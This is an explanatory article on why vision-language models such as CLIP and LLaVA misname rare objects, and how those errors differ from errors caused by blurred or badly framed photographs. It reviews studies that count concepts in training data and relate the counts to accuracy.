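# Why vision-language models misidentify rare objects, and how this differs from failures caused by distorted images

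## The two explanations and what each predicts

Vision-language models (VLMs) are neural networks that learn from images and text together. Some score how well text matches a picture, and others describe the picture in words. Blind and low-vision people use apps built on these models to identify food packets, medicines and other household items. The models name common objects well and rare ones badly, but they also fail on common objects when the photograph is blurred, rotated or badly framed. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other. For example, training on more pictures of guide canes addresses a shortage of them in the training data, but a blurred photograph of a cereal box calls for a steadier camera or a model that copes better with blur.

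A blind member of the team behind *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) described a guide cane as a collapsible, lightweight aluminum cane that blind people use. In a hypothetical case, a VLM answers "walking stick" when shown a guide cane in a well-lit, focused photograph with both ends visible. The photograph shows everything a person would need to name the object, so a better photograph would not help. The model probably made the mistake because its training data contained few guide canes but many walking sticks.

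The other example is real. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models a badly framed photograph of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper, and the other three called it Pepsi. Sprite is well known, so scarcity in the training data probably doesn't explain the mistakes.

A misidentification like the guide-cane one is a rare-object error, which happens because the model was trained on too few examples of the object. A distortion error happens because of how somebody took or altered the picture, and the model names the same object correctly in a good picture. The two errors can look very alike from outside because of how the models arrive at a name.

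### How CLIP picks a name

The easiest VLM to take apart is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. Other groups have since trained their own versions, so the name now covers a family of models. Each has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a phrase into another list of the same length. CLIP compares the two lists by their cosine similarity,

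$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

CLIP cannot name an object without a list of candidate names. The user puts each name into a template such as "a photo of a guide cane", and the text encoder turns each of the resulting sentences into an embedding. The image encoder does the same for the photograph. In the notation of *Transductive Zero-Shot and Few-Shot CLIP* (2024), CLIP then chooses

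$$\underset{k}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \cos\big(f_{\text{im}}(x),\,f_{\text{text}}(t_k)\big),$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $t_k$ is the sentence for the $k$-th name, and the two $f$s are the encoders. The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), also converts the similarities $s_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

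The temperature $\tau$ is a small number that controls how sharply the probabilities separate.

Suppose the similarities are 0.27 for "walking stick", 0.25 for "guide cane" and 0.20 for "umbrella", and $\tau$ is 0.01, which is about its value in OpenAI's released models. The probabilities are then about 88%, 12% and under 0.1%. Although the model appears confident, a change of slightly more than 0.02 in one similarity would make "guide cane" the top answer. Too little training on guide canes could cause a change that large by leaving the phrase "guide cane" with a poorly placed embedding, and blur could do the same by shifting the photograph's embedding.

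Researchers call this procedure zero-shot classification. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) defines it as selecting the object without first being given any training images of the classes. The term is a little misleading because it describes only the test, and the model's original training may have included those classes. CLIP may have been trained on thousands of captioned images of mugs and three of guide canes, and the test is zero-shot for both.

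### Where an object's training count enters

CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, 400 million of them in the original version. Training works through the pairs in batches. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the model fills in an $N \times N$ table with the similarity of every image to every caption, as *Generative Models* (2026) sets out. Only the $N$ entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs. Training pushes those up and the rest down by minimizing

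$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first logarithm rewards the model for matching image $i$ to its own caption out of all $N$ captions, and the second rewards it for matching caption $i$ to its own image. The original CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs.

This formula uses only the information that a certain caption came with a certain image, so CLIP learns an object's name only to the extent that captions with that name accompany images that show the object. Training on each such pair moves the image and caption embeddings closer together. Mugs appear in many of these pairs, from many angles and against many backgrounds, while guide canes appear in few. Training also moves the embeddings of mismatched pairs apart, which separates guide canes from walking sticks most directly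 when both appear in the same batch. If guide canes are rare, batches that contain both are even rarer.

Concept frequency is the number of training examples in which an object appears. Researchers can count the object in captions, in images, or only in examples where both include it, and the results may differ considerably. For example, a photograph may show a guide cane while its caption describes only the street, so CLIP learns little about the cane's name. If the caption instead calls the cane a walking stick, CLIP learns the wrong name.

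A few concepts take up much of any large web dataset, while a great many others appear rarely. This pattern is called the long tail. In the captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs, Massiceti and colleagues counted 10,360 mentions of mugs or cups but only 21 of guide canes, even after searching for ten different names for them. An object can be rare in web captions even if the people who use it see it every day.

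But a low count alone does not determine whether a model will recognize an object. The model might need only a few examples to learn an object with a distinctive shape, but thousands to learn one that resembles a dozen others. The text encoder can also partly interpret a phrase it has rarely processed, such as "guide cane", because both words are common. The rare-object explanation therefore describes a tendency across many objects, and a single exception does not refute it.

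### The second count in conversational models

A conversational VLM, such as LLaVA or GPT-4.1, takes a picture and a question and answers in free text. OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4.1, but LLaVA's is public, and its image encoder comes from CLIP. The encoder divides the picture into small square patches and produces a list of numbers, called a feature vector, for each patch. The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it works on vectors that stand for pieces of words. A small network called a projector therefore converts each patch's feature vector into one the language model accepts. The language model then processes the converted vectors along with the question and produces its answer one piece of a word at a time.

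These models don't use CLIP's text encoder, so they lose whatever it learned about the phrase "guide cane", and developers must teach the link between picture and name again. They do this with a second, usually much smaller dataset of captioned images and of questions with example answers (training on the questions and answers is called instruction tuning).

The number of times an object appears in the training data therefore matters at two stages. In the encoder's original training, it affects whether the features of a guide cane differ enough from those of a walking stick. In the later training, it affects whether the language model has learned to turn those features into the right words. The term "guide cane" may appear often in the language model's training text but never alongside an image. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image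 Classification?*, base their explanation on the count in this later training. If they are right, a conversational VLM can misidentify an object that its encoder represents well.

Errors are also harder to define when a model answers in free text. CLIP has to choose from the list, but a conversational VLM may answer "a white stick", which is true but not very useful. Zhang and colleagues mark an answer correct if it contains the name of the class. Garg and colleagues also require the brand and the variety, so "a can of beans" is wrong if the label reads "light red kidney beans". The choice of marking rule alone can greatly change a model's measured accuracy.

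### How photographs go wrong

Researchers who work with photographs taken by blind people use a fairly standard list of faults. Blur, usually caused by camera movement or missed focus, obscures fine detail and affects small print before large lettering. Rotation means that the object is turned away from its normal position; Garg and colleagues count a product as rotated when it lies more than 45 degrees off its natural axis. Poor framing cuts off part of the object. Occlusion, which some authors call obstruction, means that something else covers part of the object, often the hand holding it. Lighting faults include too much light, which makes surfaces look white, and too little, which makes them look black.

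Only some of these faults destroy information. Rotation keeps nearly every detail, so turning the picture back would undo most of the harm. A brand name outside the frame can't be recovered, although a model may guess it from the remaining letters or the colors of the box. It seems unfair to call the result a model failure if a person couldn't identify the object from the photograph either, so the interesting cases are those in which only the model fails.

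### What each explanation predicts

If a model misidentifies an object because it saw too few training examples of it, the errors should recur across different photographs of that object. If distortion in the image causes the errors, they should occur in distorted photographs of the object but not in clear ones.

| Test | Rare-object error | Distortion error |
|---|---|---|
| Where the errors fall | On particular objects, mostly those with low training counts | On particular photographs, including photographs of common objects |
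| Several photographs of one object | Wrong in most of them, good or bad | Right in some and wrong in others |
| A sharp, well-lit, fully framed photograph | The error remains | The error disappears |
| Clear example images of the object, or more training on it | Errors become fewer | Little change |
| Blurring or cropping a good photograph | The answer was wrong already | A right answer turns wrong |

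That test works only if the supplied examples are clear pictures. Blurred examples of a cereal box might teach a model about blur as well as about the box, which would make an improvement hard to interpret.

Errors that cluster by object do not by themselves show that rarity is the cause, because objects can be hard to identify for other reasons. Some closely resemble other objects. Some are hard to photograph, such as a can, whose curved label doesn't fit in a single picture. Others go by several names, and the researcher may have listed the least common one. To attribute the errors to rarity, a study has to show that they increase as the number of training examples of an object falls, and preferably that adding examples reduces them.

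The wrong answer alone does little to show which explanation applies, because a model with weak evidence tends to name something common whether the weakness comes from its training or from the photograph. Calling a guide cane a "walking stick" fits that pattern, and calling a blue box with the word "zero" on it "Pepsi" may fit it too.

### Why an accuracy score cannot tell them apart

Two models can both score 60% on a test of ten objects, with ten photographs of each, for different reasons. The first model fails on four of the objects every time and never fails on the other six. The second can name all ten objects but fails on four photographs of each because those four are blurred. The first model needs training data on the four objects it misses, while the second needs help with blur. This difference isn't visible in the score, which counts right and wrong answers without recording the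 object or photograph.

Real test sets mix the two causes. In *Insights into the Challenges and Opportunities of Large Multi-Modal Models*, a talk on CLIP, Massiceti pointed out that blind users photograph specialized assistive objects and are also more likely to take pictures with blur or occlusion. A low score on their photographs could come from either cause. The causes may also be correlated within a dataset. A guide cane, for example, is long and thin, so it is harder to fit in the frame than a mug.

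To separate the effects of rarity and image quality, a study must vary one while holding the other constant. It can compare rare and common objects in equally good photographs, or good and poor photographs of the same object. If it tests all four combinations, it can also check whether the effects compound. In an invented example, a model correctly names common objects in 90% of good photographs and 70% of poor ones, and rare objects in 60% of good photographs. If the two effects add, poor photographs should lower its accuracy on rare objects by the same 20 points, to 40%. In a regression, the interaction term measures any departure from that prediction.

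However, the expected combined effect depends on whether it is calculated in percentage points or odds. Poor photographs cut the odds of a correct answer on common objects from 9 to 1 to 7 to 3, a drop of 20 percentage points. The same proportional cut in odds would leave accuracy on rare objects at 28%, while the same drop in percentage points would leave it at 40%. A measured accuracy of 35% would therefore mean that poor photographs harm rare objects more than expected in percentage points, but less than expected in odds. Massiceti and colleagues report their effects in percentage points and Garg and colleagues report theirs in odds, so their interaction terms are not directly comparable.

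## Counting objects in training data and comparing the counts with accuracy

Researchers need to know how rare an object was in the training data before they can blame a misidentification on rarity. This is hard to find out for web datasets, because the objects in the images aren't labeled and the captions need not list everything in view. In 2024, two research groups found workable ways to count objects in these datasets, and both compared their counts with the accuracy of CLIP models.

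### Counting in captions and images together

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues collected 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests. Many are class names from image-classification tests such as ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. Others are nouns from prompts for image generators or from the captions of retrieval tests, in which a model matches captions to pictures. The researchers then searched for these concepts in five training datasets, ranging in size from 3 million image-text pairs to about 400 million in LAION-400M.

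Counting began with the captions. A program reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "canes" became "cane", and built an index of the captions containing each word. For a name of several words, the program looked up each word separately and kept the captions that were on every list. This is fast but crude, because a caption such as "our guide leaned on a cane" would count as a mention of a guide cane.

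The researchers used RAM++ to identify concepts in the images. This model takes a picture and a list of possible tags and estimates the probability that each tag applies. They also gave it a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4, such as that a tench is a greenish or brownish freshwater fish with reddish fins. They counted a concept as present if its estimated probability exceeded 0.7. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 let in more pictures that did not show the concept, though the 0.7 threshold misses some pictures that show it.

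The last step was to count the training examples that appeared on both lists. If 300 captions mention a tench and RAM++ detects a tench in 250 images, but only 180 examples are on both lists, the count is 180. This matched count matters most for CLIP, and it can be well below the other two. The caption and the image had no concept in common in 5% of LAION-400M's pairs and 36% of the pairs in YFCC-15M, which is made up of Flickr photographs with their users' own captions. When the researchers checked 200 pairs from each dataset by hand, the figures were 7% for LAION-400M and 40.5% for YFCC-15M.

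RAM++ is also a trained recognition model, and it may miss the same objects that CLIP misidentifies. Objects that are hard to recognize would then have both low counts and low accuracy, so the two would correlate even if rarity did not reduce accuracy. But Udandarao and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated their analysis with counts from captions alone, which RAM++ cannot affect.

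### Counting in captions alone

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted objects using only the captions of LAION-400M, which take up about 60 gigabytes, compared with about 10 terabytes for the full dataset. They focused on handling ambiguous words in the captions.

First, the researchers asked ChatGPT for common ways of referring to each concept, such as "Panthera tigris" for "tiger". They then used a string search to find every caption containing any of these names. Many of those captions were about something else, such as a tiger shark or the golfer Tiger Woods. The researchers therefore asked Llama 2, an open language model, whether the word in each caption referred to the concept as they had defined it, and discarded the captions where it did not.

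The definition matters because "Samoyed" can mean a breed of white herding dog or a member of a people of northwestern Siberia, and in ImageNet it refers to the dog. To check the filter, the researchers downloaded 32 image-text pairs per concept and adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the captions that Llama 2 kept were correct.

That check covers only the captions the filter kept, so it cannot measure how many real mentions the search missed. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that captions leave out many objects shown in the pictures. The two methods therefore make different mistakes. Caption counting would include a picture of an empty cage with "tiger" in its caption, which the intersection method would probably drop. The intersection method does not check which sense of a word a caption uses, although the image check should exclude most of the sharks.

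Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, made a third count by matching class names and dictionary synonyms with simple rules and no language model. Their counts correlated highly with those of Parashar and colleagues on most test sets, which gives some reassurance that the counts are reliable. The correlation was weaker on a test of textures, whose names, such as "bumpy", are harder to define.

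### Accuracy rises with the logarithm of the count

Udandarao and colleagues tested ten CLIP models trained on four of the datasets. They sorted the concepts into bins by count and averaged the accuracy in each bin. Every time the count went up tenfold, accuracy rose by roughly the same number of points. As a formula, this is

$$\text{accuracy}=a+b\cdot\log_{10}(\text{frequency}),$$

where $a$ is the accuracy for an object with a single training example and $b$ is the number of points gained with each tenfold increase. They call the trend log-linear. Their averages for three of the models, in percent, are:

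| Training examples of the object | ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M | ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M | ViT-B/16 trained on CC-12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4 | 60.4 | 16.5 |
| 1–10 | 46.4 | 58.9 | 25.6 |
| 10–100 | 50.5 | 62.4 | 32.1 |
| 100–1,000 | 56.0 | 67.6 | 45.7 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 65.0 | 76.7 | 57.1 |

The names starting with "ViT" refer to image encoder designs, and ViT-L/14 is the largest of the three. CC-12M is a dataset of about 12 million pairs.

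Fitting a straight line to the four nonzero averages in the first column, with each placed at the middle of its range on the logarithmic scale, gives $a\approx42.2$ and $b\approx6.1$. The line predicts an accuracy of 48.3% for an object with 10 training examples, 54.4% with 100, 60.5% with 1,000 and 66.6% with 10,000. Each step adds 6.1 points, but the first takes 90 more examples, the second 900 and the third 9,000. In general, a gain of $\Delta$ points requires $10^{\Delta/b}$ times as many examples, so a gain of 20 points would take about 1,900 times as many for this model. The phrase "exponential data" in the paper's title refers to this relationship.

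The line summarizes only the range in the table. If it continued upward, the model would need nearly 3 billion examples of a single object to reach 100% accuracy, several times the size of LAION-400M.

The lowest counts are doubtful. Models trained on LAION-400M were about as accurate on objects with a count of zero as on objects with one to ten examples. The models may have worked out unfamiliar names from familiar words, or the strict image threshold may have missed examples that were in the data. Udandarao and colleagues suspected the second explanation and left objects with a count of zero out of their main plots, although the trend remained when they included them. Models trained on the smaller CC-12M were clearly less accurate on objects with a count of zero.

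The larger LAION-400M model was about 12 points more accurate than the smaller one in every row, and its slope was 5.9, close to the smaller model's 6.1. So the extra capacity helped rare and common objects about equally and did not make the model less dependent on frequency, at least for objects with up to 10,000 examples. The researchers list the effect of model size on the slope as an open question.

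The trend also held for retrieval, for three ways of wording the prompt, and for two variants of CLIP's training method. In CC-3M and CC-12M, the trend dipped slightly among the most frequent concepts. The researchers suspect this is because very common words often have several meanings, as "watch" and "fly" do, and some cover a wide range of things, as "dog" does.

### How large the gap is

Parashar and colleagues found the same relationship within ImageNet. CLIP models name 60–80% of its pictures correctly overall but score below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake, which is among the classes named least often in captions.

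The night snake is an extreme case. The researchers also compared the least frequent fifth of the classes with the rest. A ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M had an accuracy of 55.2% on the rare classes and 64.8% on the others, a difference of 9.6 points. The same design trained on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many image-text pairs, scored 61.0% and 68.0%, a difference of 7 points. Averaged over nine tests, the differences were larger, at 13.2 points for LAION-400M and 10.2 for LAION-2B. Training on more data of the same kind therefore reduced the gap, but most of it remained.

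To test models on rare objects, Udandarao and colleagues built the Let It Wag! test from 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M, including eggnog, the letter opener, the tropical kingbird and several models of airliner. The median count for these concepts was 97.5. Counts in different web datasets correlate strongly, so objects that are rare in LAION-400M are probably rare in most others. The researchers collected about 130,000 pictures from Flickr and two search engines, an equal number for each concept. They accepted only pictures from after January 2023 to reduce overlap with training data. They also removed duplicates and checked the labels by hand.

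All 40 CLIP models tested scored lower on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. The paper describes the shortfall as up to 20 points, but its full results show gaps from about 12 to about 37 points. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, for example, scored 63.3% on ImageNet and 33.5% on Let It Wag!

Among the higher-capacity models, a line fitted to the two scores has a slope of 1.58, so a model that scores one point higher on ImageNet tends to score 1.58 points higher on the rare objects. The gap between the two scores is therefore smaller for stronger models. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the smallest scored 66.6% on ImageNet and 41.8% on the rare objects, a gap of about 25 points. The largest scored 80.1% and 63.5%, a gap of about 17 points.

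Between those two models, the error rate on ImageNet fell from 33.4% to 19.9%, a cut of about 40%. On Let It Wag! it fell from 58.2% to 36.5%, a cut of about 37%. Since these cuts are proportionally similar, the gap in percentage points shrank mainly because the smaller model made more errors on rare objects to begin with. The slope is therefore good evidence that stronger models recognize more rare objects, but weaker evidence that they have become less sensitive to rarity.

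### Other reasons why rare objects might be hard

None of these comparisons shows that low counts cause the errors, because rare objects differ from common ones in other ways.

Many rare concepts are also narrow. Let It Wag! contains many specific kinds of bird, snake, dog and aircraft. A person captioning a photograph of a prairie warbler may well write only "bird", which makes "prairie warbler" a rare phrase. But the species would be hard to tell from other warblers even if every caption named it correctly. The night snake is similarly hard to tell from the several other snakes in ImageNet. ImageNet as a whole includes many everyday objects, so comparing it with Let It Wag! doesn't separate the effect of rarity from the difficulty of telling similar things apart.

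Pooling results from many tests adds another difficulty, because some tests are easier than others. Of the 17 classification tests that Udandarao and colleagues used, CIFAR-10 has ten everyday classes and CUB has 200 bird species, so random guessing scores 10% on the first and 0.5% on the second. If common concepts come more often from the easier tests, accuracy will rise with frequency for that reason too. The comparison within ImageNet avoids this problem because the model chooses among the same 1,000 classes for every image.

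Frequent words may also name things that are easier to learn. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, a 2026 study of what captions leave out, gives colors as an example and counts "black" in 3.2% of LAION captions. When a caption mentions black, the color is usually visible in the picture, and it looks much the same on shoes as on a horse. A model might need fewer examples of such a concept than of one whose appearance varies.

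Labeling problems may also explain some of the errors. Caption writers are more likely to misname unusual objects, and test labels can be ambiguous. Wen and colleagues point out that ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". More training data would not settle which of the two a picture shows.

Udandarao and colleagues ran two controls to test other explanations. The first tested whether near-copies explain the trend. The more pictures of an object a dataset contains, the more likely some of them closely resemble the test pictures, and this alone could make a model do well on common objects. The researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test pictures from a version of LAION with 200 million pairs. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of the count, so near-copies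 do not explain the trend. The control does not address the resemblance between one warbler and another.

For the second control, the researchers used SynthCI-30M, a dataset of 30 million computer-generated images and captions, in which the common and rare concepts differ from those on the web. The trend appeared there too, so it is not peculiar to web data. This helps a little to separate rarity from difficulty, because an object that is rare on the web need not be rare in the synthetic set. But the researchers did not check whether accuracy on individual objects changed with their counts between the two datasets. The images of rare objects, which matter most here, may also be unreliable, because they found that image generators often draw rare things wrongly. For example, a model can't learn anything useful about ocarinas from a picture captioned "ocarina" that shows some other instrument.

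### Why CLIP depends on frequency less than a standard classifier

Wen and colleagues instead asked why CLIP does as well as it does on such lopsided data. Across 41 publicly released models, they measured how closely the ranking of ImageNet classes by frequency matched the ranking by accuracy. The match was weaker for CLIP than for supervised classifiers, which learn from images with fixed class labels instead of captions. It also weakened as the training datasets grew.

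To find out why, the researchers trained small CLIP models and supervised classifiers from scratch on the same images, about 450,000 ImageNet pictures with their original Flickr captions. One reason was that CLIP's training compares an image only with the captions in its batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs included only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so a rare class often faced less competition from common ones than in a supervised classifier, which chooses among all the classes at every step. When the researchers made the supervised classifier choose from a random subset of classes at each step, its bias toward common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on captions that gave only the class name. More descriptive captions reduced the bias further, and so did more data.

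In YFCC-15M, 29 ImageNet classes each appear fewer than ten times by the researchers' count. A CLIP model trained on that dataset scored at least 50% on 12 of them. Its accuracy was 100% on one class with three examples and ranged from 0% to 82% on classes with a single example. The count may have missed some examples, as Wen and colleagues note, but it seems unlikely to have missed thousands for each of these classes.

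This result is compatible with the log-linear trend, because the two studies analyzed their data differently. Udandarao and colleagues averaged many concepts in each bin, which removes the scatter between individual objects. Wen and colleagues looked at the classes one by one, where the scatter is large. When they averaged their own results in bins, models again did worse on the rare classes. Because of the scatter, though, a low count is a poor predictor of how a model will do on any particular object.

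In their results, the link between frequency and accuracy was weak on most tests for models trained on at least 400 million pairs, but it was stronger on satellite images and on fine-grained tests, such as those of birds and flowers. On ImageNet, the classes these models failed on were well separated from most others, and the models confused them mainly with a few close neighbors. Objects with close look-alikes thus seem to need more examples than distinctive ones. If so, rarity and the difficulty of fine distinctions are not simply rival explanations, because rarity may do most of its harm when a model has to tell similar objects apart.

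### Experiments that change the counts

The best way to separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty is to change how often an object appears in the training data while keeping the object and the test the same. Wen and colleagues did something close to this in their small dataset by cutting the rarest classes to one picture each, or to none. A CLIP model trained from scratch on this data failed on those classes. When they repeated the training with a text encoder from a fully trained CLIP model, accuracy on the same classes was much higher. The classes could therefore be told apart, but the first model had lacked the information to do it. The borrowed encoder's training data had probably included many pictures captioned with those class names.

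A larger experiment comes from Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*. Their main aim was to make training cheaper, but their method also amounts to a test of the frequency explanation. They grouped the images of a large web dataset into clusters by visual similarity, so that tennis pictures, for example, fell together. Some clusters had more than a million images and others fewer than a thousand. They then chose how many samples to draw from each cluster with the formula

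$$S_i=\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}\cdot T,$$

where $c_i$ is the size of cluster $i$, $T$ is the total number of samples and $\alpha$ controls the balance. With $\alpha=1$, every image has the same chance of selection. With $\alpha=0$, all clusters contribute equally. With $\alpha=2$, large clusters crowd out small ones even more than they do on the web. Suppose one cluster has a million images and another has a thousand. At $\alpha=1$ the first supplies 1,000 times as many samples as the second, and at $\alpha=0.2$ only about four times as many.

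In small training runs of equal length, the setting made a large difference:

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Let It Wag! accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.2 | 39.2 | 20.2 |
| 0.6 | 36.9 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 33.8 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 5.1 |

In a longer run, Liang and colleagues compared $\alpha=0.2$ with random sampling, using the same number of training samples for both. Accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on ImageNet and from 36.2% to 46.5% on Let It Wag!. The Let It Wag! test used the same images and labels for both models, covering the same 290 rare, fine-grained concepts. The models differed only in how training was divided between common and rare kinds of image, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap on Let It Wag! to the difficulty of the objects.

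The experiment tests concept frequency imperfectly, because the clusters group similar-looking images and do not correspond exactly to objects, and the researchers did not report how many more times each of the 290 concepts came up. Drawing fewer samples from the largest clusters also removes a lot of repetition, which may help in its own right and could explain why ImageNet improved too. Still, the rare concepts gained more than three times as many points as ImageNet did, as the rare-object explanation predicts. The gain also came without any new pictures, since the method repeats existing images from the small clusters.

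Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, studied the second stage of training conversational VLMs, in which the language model learns to use the image encoder's features. They left chosen concepts out of the paired images and text at this stage. The resulting model failed to recognize a missing concept even though its image encoder and language model had each already learned it. A count of zero is the extreme case of rarity, so this result supports Zhang and colleagues' emphasis on counts at the second stage. Gideoni and colleagues argue that scale alone won't remove the problem, because images and text contain different information, and so the representations learned from them arrange the same concepts differently.

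### Common objects in unusual company

Counts of single objects leave out what appears beside them. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, asked whether CLIP does worse on a common object when it appears next to something it rarely accompanies. Two rare words will seldom share a caption simply because each is rare, so the researchers needed a measure that corrects for this. They used pointwise mutual information,

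$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If each of two words appears in 1% of captions, chance alone would put them together in 0.01%. A pair that appears together in 0.1% of captions has a PMI of about 2.3 (using natural logarithms), and a pair that appears together in 0.001% has a PMI of about −2.3.

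Researchers calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict, for pairs of words that each occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M's captions. They then used an image generator to produce 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, such as a blueberry muffin on a marksman's rifle. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 14 percentage points less accurate at naming the ImageNet object in the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than in the 5% with the highest. In a comparison of model sizes, a much larger model reduced this gap only slightly, from 14.8 points to 13.4.

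Generated pictures of unusual pairings might be worse pictures, so Qu and Xie also edited real ones. They pasted a small image of a second object, at most a tenth of the original's size, at a random spot on an ImageNet photograph. Accuracy was 10 points lower with the least expected second objects than with the most expected ones. The pasted image may hide part of the main object, but this can happen with any second object, so covering alone should not produce the difference. Training CLIP further on edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new photographs edited in the same way, but made almost no difference on the generated pictures.

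The effect also appeared in the conversational model LLaVA-1.5. When its image encoder came from a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, accuracy on two visual question-answering tests was 15 points lower for the least expected combinations of words. With OpenAI's encoder, the differences were 10 and 13 points. These tests are less controlled than the pasted photographs, since questions about unusual combinations may be harder for other reasons.

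*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never occurred together in its training data, although each object occurred separately. The test images came from two collections of ordinary photographs. When CLIP had to find the right photograph for a caption, it did nearly as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. Its success was predicted by the geometric mean of the individual objects' training counts, which a single rare object pulls down sharply. For a picture with one object seen a million times and another seen 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000.

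CLIP may cope well with mildly new combinations of objects but do poorly on very odd ones, which would reconcile the two studies. Wiedemer and colleagues called a combination new if the full set of objects in the picture had never appeared together, so a photograph of a table, a dog, a lamp and a kite could qualify even if every pair among them was familiar. Their pictures were also of real scenes, which rarely contain pairs as unlikely as a muffin on a rifle. Qu and Xie compared the most expected pairs with the most unexpected, and asked CLIP to name one object when it could mistakenly name the other.

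Errors on the pasted photographs are hard to sort by cause. The main object is often common and clearly pictured, but the model misidentifies it because of what lies next to it. This is neither a rare-object error nor quite a distortion error, and a photograph of a cereal box on a bathroom shelf could cause it too. A fair comparison of rare and common objects would therefore use photographs of both in similar surroundings.

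## Testing newer models whose training data is secret

Researchers can measure how rare an object is by counting its appearances in the training data when a model was trained on a public dataset such as LAION-400M. But the developers of most leading models keep their training data secret, including many who let anyone download the model. Nobody outside OpenAI can look up how many pictures of guide canes GPT-4.1 was trained on, for example. Researchers who test such models on rare objects usually estimate rarity from the object's popularity on Wikipedia instead.

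### Popularity as a substitute for a count

The most common measure is page views, the number of times people open an object's Wikipedia article in a set period. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) uses monthly views, and *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) uses views over 90 days. The idea is that people also photograph and write about the things they look up.

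Wikipedia page views are only a loose guide to how often an object appears in a model's training images. People rarely look up things they already know, such as can openers. A widely read article may also cover a subject with few photographs, such as a medieval king or a trial held without cameras. Views also rise and fall with the news, so a recent figure may reflect interest that began after a model's training ended. Many household items have no article of their own. Wikipedia might cover the guide cane only within a broader article on white canes, and it is unlikely to have a page for one supermarket's kidney beans.

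Another measure is the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on the subject. This number is steadier than page views, but it favors things known in many countries. A snack eaten throughout one country could rank below a minor castle with articles in 30 languages, even if the snack appears in far more photographs.

Pengpun and colleagues compared 15 measures, including these two, article length, and the number of facts recorded in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. For each measure, they listed the lowest-scoring 5% of the entities (particular people, places, events or things) in a test. On average, only 37% of the entities that appeared on either of two lists appeared on both, so two lists of 100 would typically share about 54. The lists would be nearly identical if all the measures captured the same kind of rarity. The article on India's 2016 withdrawal of high-value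 banknotes had 36,000 views and 980 editors, but Wikidata held only 11 facts about the event. The Muttahida Qaumi Movement, a Pakistani political party, had a minimal English article but 287 incoming links in Wikidata.

Word frequency in a public training dataset is probably a closer substitute. In *WorldVQA*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) ranked entities by how often their names occur in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, an open project to rebuild CLIP's training data. Udandarao and colleagues found that counts in different web datasets correlate strongly, so this ranking may be fairly close to one based on the secret data. It still has the usual problems of caption counts, and it can't account for pictures that a company bought or generated.

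### Accuracy by page views

ViQuAE tests models with questions about entities that are pictured but not named. For example, a question might pair a photo of the Eiffel Tower with the text "When was this tower built?" Mohammad and Bayazıt divided the entities into four bands by monthly page views and tested two systems that search a collection of text before answering, their own SKIP and the older RA-CM3.

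| Monthly page views | SKIP accuracy (%) | RA-CM3 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 41.2 | 40.3 |
| 100–1,000 | 54.2 | 52.7 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| Over 10,000 | 74.3 | 71.1 |

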